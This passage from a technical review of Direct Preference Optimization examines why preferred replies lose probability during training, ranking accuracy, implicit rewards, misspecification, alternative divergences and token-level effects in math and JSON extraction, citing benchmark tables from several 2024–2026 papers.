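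- The log-probability of the preferred reply changes by an additional (1 − f) g_w·g_l.
- The margin changes by an additional (1 − f)(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

The first quantity was positive for 71.4 percent of UltraFeedback's test pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7 percent. So for most pairs, weakening the push against the rejected reply helps the preferred reply but reduces the margin.

Even with f = 0.95, DPO-Shift had a large effect on held-out text. Yang and colleagues report a perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) of 19.0 on the preferred test replies after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift. The log-probability of these replies was therefore higher after DPO-Shift by an average of about 1.45 nats per token, or 145 nats over a reply of 100 tokens.

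A smaller f made the preferred replies more probable, but f = 0.5, the smallest value tested, produced the lowest MT-Bench score of any fixed setting, 6.12 for Llama and 6.15 for Qwen. Both scores are below those of plain DPO, though above those of the models before DPO. Llama scored 6.74 at f = 0.9 and 6.44 at f = 0.95, so differences of a few tenths between settings are probably noise. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift with f close to 1 consistently beat DPO, but the judge in that test also saw the dataset's reference answer and had to reward replies close to it, which favours a method designed to keep such answers probable.

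### How many replies can share a gain

Suppose a model gives one good reply a probability of 1 percent, while 999 other good replies share 49 percent and bad replies make up the remaining half. Training then raises the total for good replies to 80 percent and spreads it evenly among them. The first reply's probability falls to 0.08 percent, a drop of 2.5 nats in log probability, but the chance of getting a good reply rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the question had only one correct answer, the same drop would make the model much less likely to answer correctly.

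Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, develop this idea with entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. They divide the trained model's probability for each reply by the reference model's, then rescale the ratios to sum to one, which gives a distribution describing what training added. They argue that if this distribution is more spread out than the reference model's, training flattens the model's peaks. Preferred replies lose probability because they often lie near those peaks. General chat should produce this pattern because its preferences combine many criteria, such as style, helpfulness and safety.

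Their estimates for Mistral 7B agree. On UltraFeedback prompts, the reference model's entropy was 375 nats, and the estimated entropy of what the preferences encode was between 464 and 696 nats, depending on β. On Magpie-Pro, another chat dataset, the reference model's entropy was 418 nats and the estimate for the preferences was between 694 and 882. Preferred replies became less likely during DPO on both datasets.

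To test the effect on quality, Won and colleagues built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the log-probability of the preferred replies without raising that of the rejected ones. They trained it on Magpie-Pro and a second dataset, Magpie-G27, and compared it with DPO at four values of β on two chat benchmarks.

| Training data and method | Arena-Hard, win rate | WildBench, Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, DPO | 18.5–23.4% | 1142–1147 |
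| Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG | 19.6% | 1130 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO | 25.4–30.0% | 1137–1149 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO-PG | 24.0% | 1130 |

DPO-PG did worse in all but one comparison, though it did better than DPO on a group of eight question-answering benchmarks. Raising the preferred reply's own probability seems to help when a question has one right answer, and to help less or even hurt in open conversation.

The link between entropy and flattening is less secure than these scores. Won and colleagues support it with a qualitative argument, not a proof, and they mark one of their entropy estimates as unstable. Longer replies also tend to have higher total entropy, so a change in length could explain part of the difference. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect conflicts with the link, because next-token probabilities became more concentrated during DPO in the models they tested. They used smaller models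 and trained for more epochs, which may explain the conflict, but no experiment has settled it.

### When a ranking flips

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define a model's ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined had a ranking accuracy below 60 percent on common datasets, including UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, two DPO models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, each ranked 42 percent of pairs correctly, less than chance. Preferred replies are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. When log-probabilities were averaged per token, the figures rose to 54 and 53 percent.

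The reference model explains much of this. Let c be the number of nats by which it favours the rejected reply:

$$c = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

By the definition of the margin m, the trained model favours the preferred reply by m − c nats. The ranking is therefore correct only once m exceeds c. The loss falls steadily as m grows, so this is equivalent to a condition on the loss for that pair:

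$$L < -\log\sigma(\beta c) = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta c}\big)$$

The table gives the threshold for β = 0.1. Its last column shows the pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−βm), when its ranking flips. The loss starts at 0.693 and the weight at 0.5.

| Reference model's error c | Loss must fall below | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 |
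| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

An error of 50 nats is not extreme for chat. If each token lowers a reply's log-probability by 2.5 nats on average, a preferred reply that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-probability 50 nats lower. By the time DPO has closed most of that gap, the pair contributes almost nothing to the update. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs whose rankings were hardest to reverse were substantially longer than the easy ones.

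DPO training of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Anthropic dialogue data had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its lowest point. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Results were similar for GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B.

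Even perfect training would leave some rankings wrong. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by (α/(1−α))^{1/β}. With three raters in four and β = 0.1, this factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is 11 nats. A pair that starts 20 nats in the wrong order should therefore stay misranked. Chen and colleagues calculated that Zephyr would reach 90 to 100 percent accuracy under ideal training, depending on β, compared with the 42 percent they observed. For unanimous pairs the ideal ratio is infinite, so they substituted an α slightly below 1, and the ideal figures depend partly on that choice.

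### Ranking accuracy and the quality of samples

A chat model with low ranking accuracy can still write good replies. The two replies in a pair are both so improbable that the model will almost certainly write neither, so their order is weak evidence about the replies it does write. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model could learn to classify the pairs perfectly and still write poor text.

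Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate by sampling 500 replies from Pythia at successive points in DPO training and having GPT-4 judge them against a baseline. At first, the two measures rose together. As the parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. When the researchers varied the strength of the reference term in the loss, the two measures also agreed if the term was strong enough to keep the model close to its starting point. They suspect that pursuing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

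Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme gap between ranking and generating in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of paths through a graph. The preferred path was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every vertex once and returns to the start, and the rejected path was not. On new graphs, the model's implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle 99.3 percent of the time, but the model could not generate a single valid cycle. This is possible because the implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a gap of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than e^{δ/β}. If correct answers are extremely rare before training, they can therefore remain extremely rare afterward.

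### The implicit reward as a judge of new replies

The implicit reward depends on how much a reply's probability has changed from the reference model's, so it can order a pair correctly when the raw probabilities do not. It can also score replies that were not in the training data, so it can be used to test how well what DPO has learned generalizes. Razin and colleagues compared it with an explicit reward model. Both start from the same language model and use the same pairs and form of loss. The explicit model computes its score as the inner product of a learned vector and the hidden state at the end of the reply, while the implicit reward is computed from token probabilities.

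They trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback and again on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. The table shows how often each kind of reward was higher for the better reply. "Reworded" means paraphrased or translated replies for UltraFeedback, and a different set of mathematical solutions for RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test replies | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
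|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was less accurate on ordinary chat and on reworded replies. Razin and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on particular tokens. In their simplest case, every reply is one token and the hidden states are fixed, so training changes only the output vectors of the two tokens in each pair. The relative probabilities of tokens outside the training pairs never change, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if their hidden states resemble those of the training replies.

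In practice, the implicit reward can rank replies worse than chance. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained models to prefer agreement, and then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward ranked all the paraphrases correctly, while the implicit reward ranked about 2 percent correctly. Different words for the same thing compete for probability at the same point in a sentence, so training that makes one way of agreeing more likely can make the others less likely, and training that makes one way of disagreeing less likely can make the others more likely.

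Equivalent wordings do not automatically benefit from training, which complicates the idea that good replies share the gain. However, the paraphrase experiment used only eight replies. On UltraFeedback, which has many different replies, accuracy on reworded text was well above chance, so the preference carried over to new wordings, though weakly. Varied data may be part of the reason DPO works in chat. The implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code after chat training also shows that it learns more than surface wording, though Razin and colleagues do not establish the cause of that advantage.

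### Where the pairs come from

The DPO loss is computed only from the replies in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what this leaves undetermined. Suppose a prompt has one pair, with probabilities of 2 percent for the preferred reply and 1 percent for the rejected one. If both probabilities fall by a factor of ten, the margin and the loss stay the same. The 2.7 percentage points of probability they lose can go to any other replies, good or bad, without affecting the loss.

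They also analyse a single update when each reply can change independently. The change in a reply's log-probability is proportional to

$$P_{\text{true}}(y\text{ wins}) - P_{\theta}(y\text{ wins})$$

where the first term is how often the reply really beats the replies paired with it, and the second is how often the implicit reward predicts that it will. Before training, every implicit reward is zero and the second term is one half. A decent reply that appears only against better ones therefore loses probability in the first step. A reply that never appears receives no direct signal at all.

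Real models share parameters between replies, so training on one reply also changes the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the preferred reply became more likely, as did a reply with a similar meaning, noticeably so, while unrelated replies barely changed. After a step on a batch of pairs, many preferred replies became less likely. These indirect effects do not guarantee that good replies outside the data will become more likely.

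The quality of the replies in the dataset matters for the same reason. Kim and colleagues show in a simplified model that more frequent high-quality replies strengthen the gradient. They recommend online DPO, in which each round samples new pairs from the current model and uses that model as the next reference. As the model improves, so do the replies in the data. Updating the reference also keeps the model near it, where Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together.

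On-policy pairs can still have unwanted effects. In the refusal experiment, training models on many near-identical pairs of their own answers made them refuse less. Sampling from the current model ensures that the pairs cover what it writes, but someone still has to check that the two replies in each pair differ in a useful way. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes using ambiguous pairs to judge small changes to the model, by whether each change makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of training directly on the margin of those pairs.

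Won and colleagues derive an ideal source for the rejected replies, on the assumption that the preferred ones come from the reference model. If π\* is the model that training should produce, the rejected replies should follow

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

This distribution contains more of the replies that the improved model would write less often. The formula cannot be applied directly because π\* is unknown before training, but it implies that neither the largest nor the smallest possible contrast between two replies is always best.

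### When the best solution is out of reach

The derivation of DPO assumes that a model can represent any distribution over replies. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies, so changing the probability of one reply changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the model can express, giving more weight to pairs of replies that appear more often in the data. A different mixture of pairs can therefore produce a different model, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

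Their example has three replies, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^{−θ} and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with one third for each reply and an average reward of 1. Raising A in this model necessarily lowers B. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, and θ rises toward 1/β. If nearly all are between A and B, θ falls toward −1/(2β). With β = 2, the results are:

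| Main comparison in the data | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| A against C | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 0.88 |
| A against B | 25.4% | 41.9% | 32.7% | 1.09 |

In the second row, the best reply has lost probability to a worse one and the average reward has fallen, even though the preference labels match the true rewards. This is more serious than ordinary likelihood displacement, in which the margin between the preferred and rejected replies still grows. It happens despite the reference model's broad coverage, with all three replies starting at a probability of one third. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward.

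Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable reward term for each training reply. A constraint keeps these terms from changing the solution that RLHF would reach. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1 to 32.6 percent. AuxDPO's gain shows that DPO left room for improvement on the same data, but not that misspecification caused the shortfall. The questions also test knowledge more than chat.

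Pooling different people's preferences can also favour the reply with the lower average reward. Suppose reply A's reward is 1 higher than reply B's for 70 percent of users, and B's is 10 higher than A's for the other 30 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 51 percent of comparisons, although B has the higher average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from such data without information about who made each judgement.

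### Replacing the KL penalty

Another line of work changes the penalty for leaving the reference model. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures of the form

$$D_f(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

with f(t) = t ln t. Other choices of f lead to losses like DPO's in which the derivative f′ takes the place of the logarithm. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* shows that this works, under mild conditions, exactly when f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero.

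The paper then identifies a weakness in the KL version. The DPO loss also corresponds to a second objective, which penalizes only replies in the dataset. If some reply outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimal solution lowers every reply in the data to at most t₀ times its reference probability, where t₀ ≤ 1 is the point at which f is smallest. For KL, t₀ is 1/e, so the log-probability of each of these replies falls at least one nat below its reference value. Resisting this displacement requires an f whose minimum lies at 1 or above, though the paper does not prove that this is sufficient.

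Its loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (ln t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1. In effect, it divides β by the ratio t for each reply, so the penalty tightens as a reply loses probability. In the experiment on Reddit summaries, preferred replies still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred replies that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6 percent kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. After four epochs, SquaredPO's summaries beat the starting model's 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.7 percent for DPO's. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench, at 7.924 and 7.925.

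Part of this stability may come from the choice of β. Both methods used β = 0.01, but that value restricts SquaredPO much more. If the preferred reply's log-probability stays the same and the rejected reply's falls by 5 nats, SquaredPO's loss drops to about 0.0006. DPO would need a margin of 742 nats to reach the same loss. After such a small shift, SquaredPO's loss therefore does little to change the model further, which is consistent with a win rate that stayed near 50 percent. Comparing SquaredPO with DPO at a larger β, or stopping both methods at the same KL divergence, would show how much of the benefit comes from the new penalty.

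## Mathematical solutions and structured records: pairs that differ in a few tokens

Two solutions to an arithmetic problem can match line by line until one drops a carry, and two records extracted from the same document can differ only in one label. Such pairs have caused trouble for DPO since early 2024, even though they seem ideal for it because they differ only in what makes one of them wrong. A correct answer also has fewer good substitutes than a chat reply, so any probability it loses is more likely to go to a mistake.

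### What cancels and what remains

Let k be the first position at which the preferred and rejected outputs differ. Before k, both outputs have the same tokens after the same context, so their per-token log-ratios are equal and drop out of the margin:

$$m = \sum_{t\ge k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}$$

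This holds for any parameter values, so the shared opening contributes nothing to the gradient. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that DPO therefore does not directly increase the model's confidence in a token in the shared opening, even when that confidence is low. The token's probability can still change, because training on later positions changes parameters that the model also uses to predict the opening.

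After position k, the terms for the two texts need not cancel, even where the tokens are the same again. Suppose a correct solution ends in "350 + 375 = 725" and an incorrect one ends in "350 + 375 = 625" because of a missed carry. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the texts first differ at the 7 and the 6. Both continue with 2 and 5, but after different digits. DPO raises the probability of the 2 and the 5 after the 7 and lowers it after the 6, although neither is part of the mistake.

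Together, these two pushes can make the correct text less likely. The push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the model gives the 2 a probability of 0.9 after the 7 and 0.8 after the 6, the downward push is twice as large as the upward push (0.2 versus 0.1). If the model also treats the two contexts as nearly the same, most of each push carries over to the other context, and the 2 becomes less likely even after the correct 7.

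*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for pairs that differ in one token. The proof assumes that the model predicts the shared ending more confidently after the preferred token than after the rejected one, and that the two contexts share their logits. After one small step, the log-probability of the preferred text is unchanged before the difference, higher at the difference and lower at every position after it. A longer shared ending therefore means a larger total drop in log-probability after the difference.

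One experiment trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", training made the correct answer more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", training made the correct answer less likely, and the drop was larger when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the matching words in the two answers were strongly aligned, while those of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.

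*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses an extreme case, a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and has one adjustable score per word. Training this model with DPO on a single pair moves probability away from the preferred text and toward texts made up only of the words that most distinguish it from the rejected one. For the sentiment answers, that would be "positive positive positive". Real language models depend on word order, but the example shows that the DPO loss can fall even as the preferred text becomes less likely.

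### Edit distance and the added likelihood term

Pal and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Smaug* (2024). They observed that preferred answers lost probability during DPO when the edit distance within the pairs was small, and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that accuracy can fall on such data too. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the scaled margin. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the loss is

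$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta m-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty in DPO-Positive is zero as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, each further nat of log-probability the preferred answer loses lowers the expression inside the sigmoid by β + λ instead of β. Making the rejected answer less likely still reduces the loss, unless it also lowers the preferred answer's probability too far. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs of summaries, plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both summaries, while DPO-Positive raised that of the preferred one.

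According to *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024), mathematics is especially vulnerable because correct and incorrect solutions follow similar steps, so some pairs in mathematical datasets differ by a single token. In the paper's example, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the incorrect one 0.05. The correct token is already far more likely, but the gap in log-probability is only 2.8 nats. With β = 0.1, a margin of this size lowers the pair's weight in the gradient only from 0.5 to 0.43.

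Training therefore keeps widening the margin between the chosen and rejected text long after the model has learned the answer. A token that starts at a probability of one half can gain at most 0.7 nats of log probability. Reducing the loss to 0.1 takes a margin of 22.5 nats, so nearly all of that has to come from making the rejected text less likely, by a factor of about three billion. A larger β would stop this sooner, but Mao and colleagues warn that it would leave the model undertrained on pairs with less overlap.

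Another remedy adds an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the answer. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, this term always applies. It also trains the shared opening, which DPO leaves out.

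The added term becomes stronger relative to DPO as the pair's weight falls during training. With β = 0.1, α = 1 and a 100-token answer, DPO initially pushes the preferred answer up with a strength of 0.05, and the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.01. Once the pair's weight has fallen to 0.1, both have a strength of 0.01. Only DPO pushes the rejected answer down, so the preferred answer then receives twice as strong a push as the rejected one, which makes displacement less likely.

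Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of questions, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). For each GSM8K problem, the model wrote 30 solutions, and the researchers formed up to ten pairs, each with one solution that reached the right answer and one that did not. The table gives accuracy after one round of training.

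| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Supervised, on the preferred solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, combining supervised training with DPO gave much higher accuracy than either method alone. Supervised training alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, and DPO alone lowered the probability of correct ones. On MATH, supervised training accounts for most of the gain. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions first and then running plain DPO did not work as well as combining the two, reaching 60.3 percent on GSM8K and 10.5 percent on MATH. Further rounds of the combined training, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6 percent.

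The change in likelihood does not fully explain these differences. With plain DPO, the correct solutions became clearly less likely on GSM8K and slightly more likely on both MATH and ARC-Challenge, but DPO helped on ARC-Challenge and not on MATH. The experiment does not isolate the effect of edit distance, because two independently sampled solutions can differ throughout. Pang and colleagues caution that the term may be unnecessary when the pairs come from other models.

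*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the combined loss as a standard recipe for reasoning tasks, and TRL, a widely used training library, has a ready-made setting for it. The loss is less suitable for chat. Mao and colleagues report that adding likelihood terms and removing pairs with small edit distances both prevent collapse on mathematical data but often do poorly on chat and question-answering benchmarks.

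Small differences are not always harmful. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared chat datasets built from the same prompts and found that datasets with a smaller average edit distance between paired responses tended to produce larger gains on the AlpacaEval benchmark (a correlation of −0.51). They suggest that closer pairs contain fewer irrelevant differences, such as writing style. But even the close pairs in their main datasets differed by more than 300 tokens on average, so the finding is weak evidence about pairs that differ by one token.

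### Structured records

Information extraction produces pairs that differ in only a few tokens. A model reads a text and writes a list of records in JSON, a format of named fields, brackets and quotation marks. Changing one label makes a record wrong but leaves nearly every other token the same. Fodeh and colleagues studied two such tasks. In PV-Miner, the model labels passages in messages between patients and clinicians. In SciERC, it extracts entities, the relations between them and repeated mentions of the same entity (coreference) from scientific abstracts.

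They describe two ways DPO fails here. In gradient dilution, part of the update goes to brackets, field names and other tokens that do not affect correctness. Only 20.0 percent of the tokens in PV-Miner outputs and 13.4 percent in SciERC outputs encode a scored decision. In preferred-token erosion, the margin between the preferred and rejected records grows while a correct but uncertain token becomes less likely. For example, the log-probability might fall by 0.5 nats for the correct label, rise by 0.2 for the other preferred tokens combined and fall by 3 for the rejected record. The margin would then grow by 2.7 nats even though the model had become less likely to write the correct label.

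Token counts overstate dilution. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note that the absolute values in the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits sum to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.999 contributes 0.002. At the first differing position, the combined gradient of the two tokens has a size of 2, as much as a thousand such brackets. But the imbalance can shrink during training, because lowering a rejected token's probability increases 1 − p and so makes its next gradient larger. Fodeh and colleagues measured some gradient on formatting tokens in existing methods.

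Their method, TAB-PO, changes both the data and the loss. Experts supplied 40 percent of the pairs from cases that annotators found ambiguous. The rest came from the supervised model's mistakes on validation data. To create a rejected output, the researchers took a correct output and swapped a label for one that the model often confused with it, deleted a record, inserted a false one or altered a link between records. The rejected output was always valid JSON.

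To the DPO loss they added a supervised term that covers only the uncertain tokens. If G is the set of positions at which the preferred token has a probability below a threshold τ, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

The standard settings were τ = 0.87 and λ = 0.5. When no token is below the threshold, the added term is zero.

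The table shows three models' F1 scores on SciERC. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model finds.

| Model and task | Supervised only | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, relations | 22.5 | 25.2 | 27.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, coreference | 9.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relations | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 56.6 |
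| Llama-3.1-8B, coreference | 40.2 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, relations | 53.3 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, coreference | 49.6 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 60.8 |

Across six models, TAB-PO gained an average of 5.8 points over supervised training on SciERC and 3.8 on PV-Miner. DPO-Positive gained far less, although it also protects the preferred output. This may be because DPO-Positive only stops the probability of the whole output from falling below its reference value, while TAB-PO keeps pushing up the probability of each uncertain token until it reaches 0.87. TAB-PO's advantage could therefore come more from teaching the model correct tokens it had not yet learned than from protecting tokens against DPO.

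The ablations do not include a run with the supervised term and no preference loss, which would test that explanation. They do show that the strength of the term matters little, since reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's F1 on PV-Miner's finest labels only from 78.1 to 77.0. Lowering τ to 0.25, however, cut F1 to 48.6. Lost protection alone cannot explain that score, because plain DPO has no protection and reached 70.7. The division by |G| may be a cause, because it puts the full weight of the term on one or two very unlikely tokens when only those fall below the threshold.

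### Weighting the tokens

TAB-PO's standard version still sums the token log-ratios with equal weight. Giving more weight to the tokens that decide correctness raised F1 by 0.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the measure. Other recent methods change DPO mainly by adding such weights.

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, multiply each token's log-ratio by a credit that averages one within each output. A small network computes the credit from how far the token's probability has already moved and from how uncertain the reference model was at that position. The credits change throughout training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM, the results were:

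| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed credits | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Fixed credits were barely better than DPO, so unequal weights alone did not produce the large gains. Se-DPO produced them on two benchmarks but scored below the untrained model on MT-Bench. Besides redistributing the signal, its credit network can lower the preference loss without any change in the language model. The network is trained on that same loss, and it can enlarge the weighted margin by giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities have already moved.

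Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, reweights only the tokens of the rejected output. Before training, they compute a gradient for every rejected token and compare it with the gradient of the preferred answer and with the average gradient over all preferred answers. A token whose gradient points the same way gets a low weight, because making it less likely would also make good answers less likely. With Olmo-3-7B and about 209,000 pairs, GAW-PO scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. It also kept improving at small values of β, where DPO deteriorated sharply.

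The weights come from a sigmoid whose input lies between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the whole rejected side, much as DPO-Shift does with its constant factor f. The two sides also no longer cancel in the shared opening, because each token there counts fully on the preferred side and only partly on the rejected side. This leaves a net upward push of 27 to 73 percent of its usual strength, so for nearly identical pairs GAW-PO includes something close to a likelihood term. Comparing GAW-PO with a version that uses one constant weight of the same average size would separate this effect from that of weighting tokens differently.

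Neither result proves that uniform summation is a mistake. The sum follows from the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities and does not assume that all tokens matter equally. A token whose probability barely changes contributes little. With unequal weights, the total is no longer the log-probability of the output, and part of DPO's derivation is no longer exact. Token-specific weights replace Z(x), which cancels, with a term for every context. These terms need not cancel, because the two outputs have different contexts after their first difference. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead define preferences between individual tokens and estimate a correction for the difference between their contexts.

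### How the tokenizer changes the pair

Which tokens count as shared depends on where the tokenizer splits the text. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 keeps up to three digits in one token. In the two sums above, splitting into single digits leaves two identical digit tokens after the mistake, while grouping up to three digits leaves none.

Suppose the digit model gives the 7 a probability of 0.5 and the 6 a probability of 0.25, and each later digit has a probability of 0.9 after the 7 and 0.8 after the 6. The correct answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 percent, and the incorrect one has a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16 percent. The other model gives the whole numbers 725 and 625 these same probabilities. Each model takes one step that changes its logits by the gradient of the margin. The digit model shares its logits for the later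 digits between the two contexts.

| | One token per digit | One token per number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 7, 2, 5 | 725 |
| Incorrect answer | 6, 2, 5 | 625 |
| Identical tokens after the difference | 2 | 0 |
| Correct answer before the step | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Correct answer after the step | 63.2% | 69.0% |

In the digit model, the probability of the 7 rises from 50 to 79.9 percent, but the probabilities of the 2 and the 5 each fall from 90 to 89.0 percent. Without those two drops, the probability of the correct answer would have reached 64.7 percent. The effect is small for two digits, but if a long explanation followed the answer in both texts, the same drop on about 40 tokens would cancel the gain from the 7.

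The position of the error also matters. If the incorrect answer were 724, then for the digit model the two answers would share the 7 and the 2 and differ only in the last digit, so DPO would train only that digit. For the other model, DPO would still compare two whole numbers.

Spaces can have a larger effect because, as with the one-word answers, a word with a space in front of it is a different token. If only one output begins with a space, the outputs differ from the first token onward and have no shared opening to cancel. In JSON, an extra space after a colon can make two records differ from that point on, so both need identical formatting.

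Errors can also arise at the boundary between prompt and reply. Take the prompt "Answer: ", with a space at the end, and the reply "Yes". A typical tokenizer splits the prompt alone into three tokens, "Answer", ":" and " ", and the combined text into "Answer", ":" and " Yes". A training program that tokenizes the combined text and skips the first three tokens as the prompt would therefore skip the reply too. If the rejected reply were "No", the margin would stay at zero throughout training. Chat formats usually avoid this by placing a special marker between prompt and reply.

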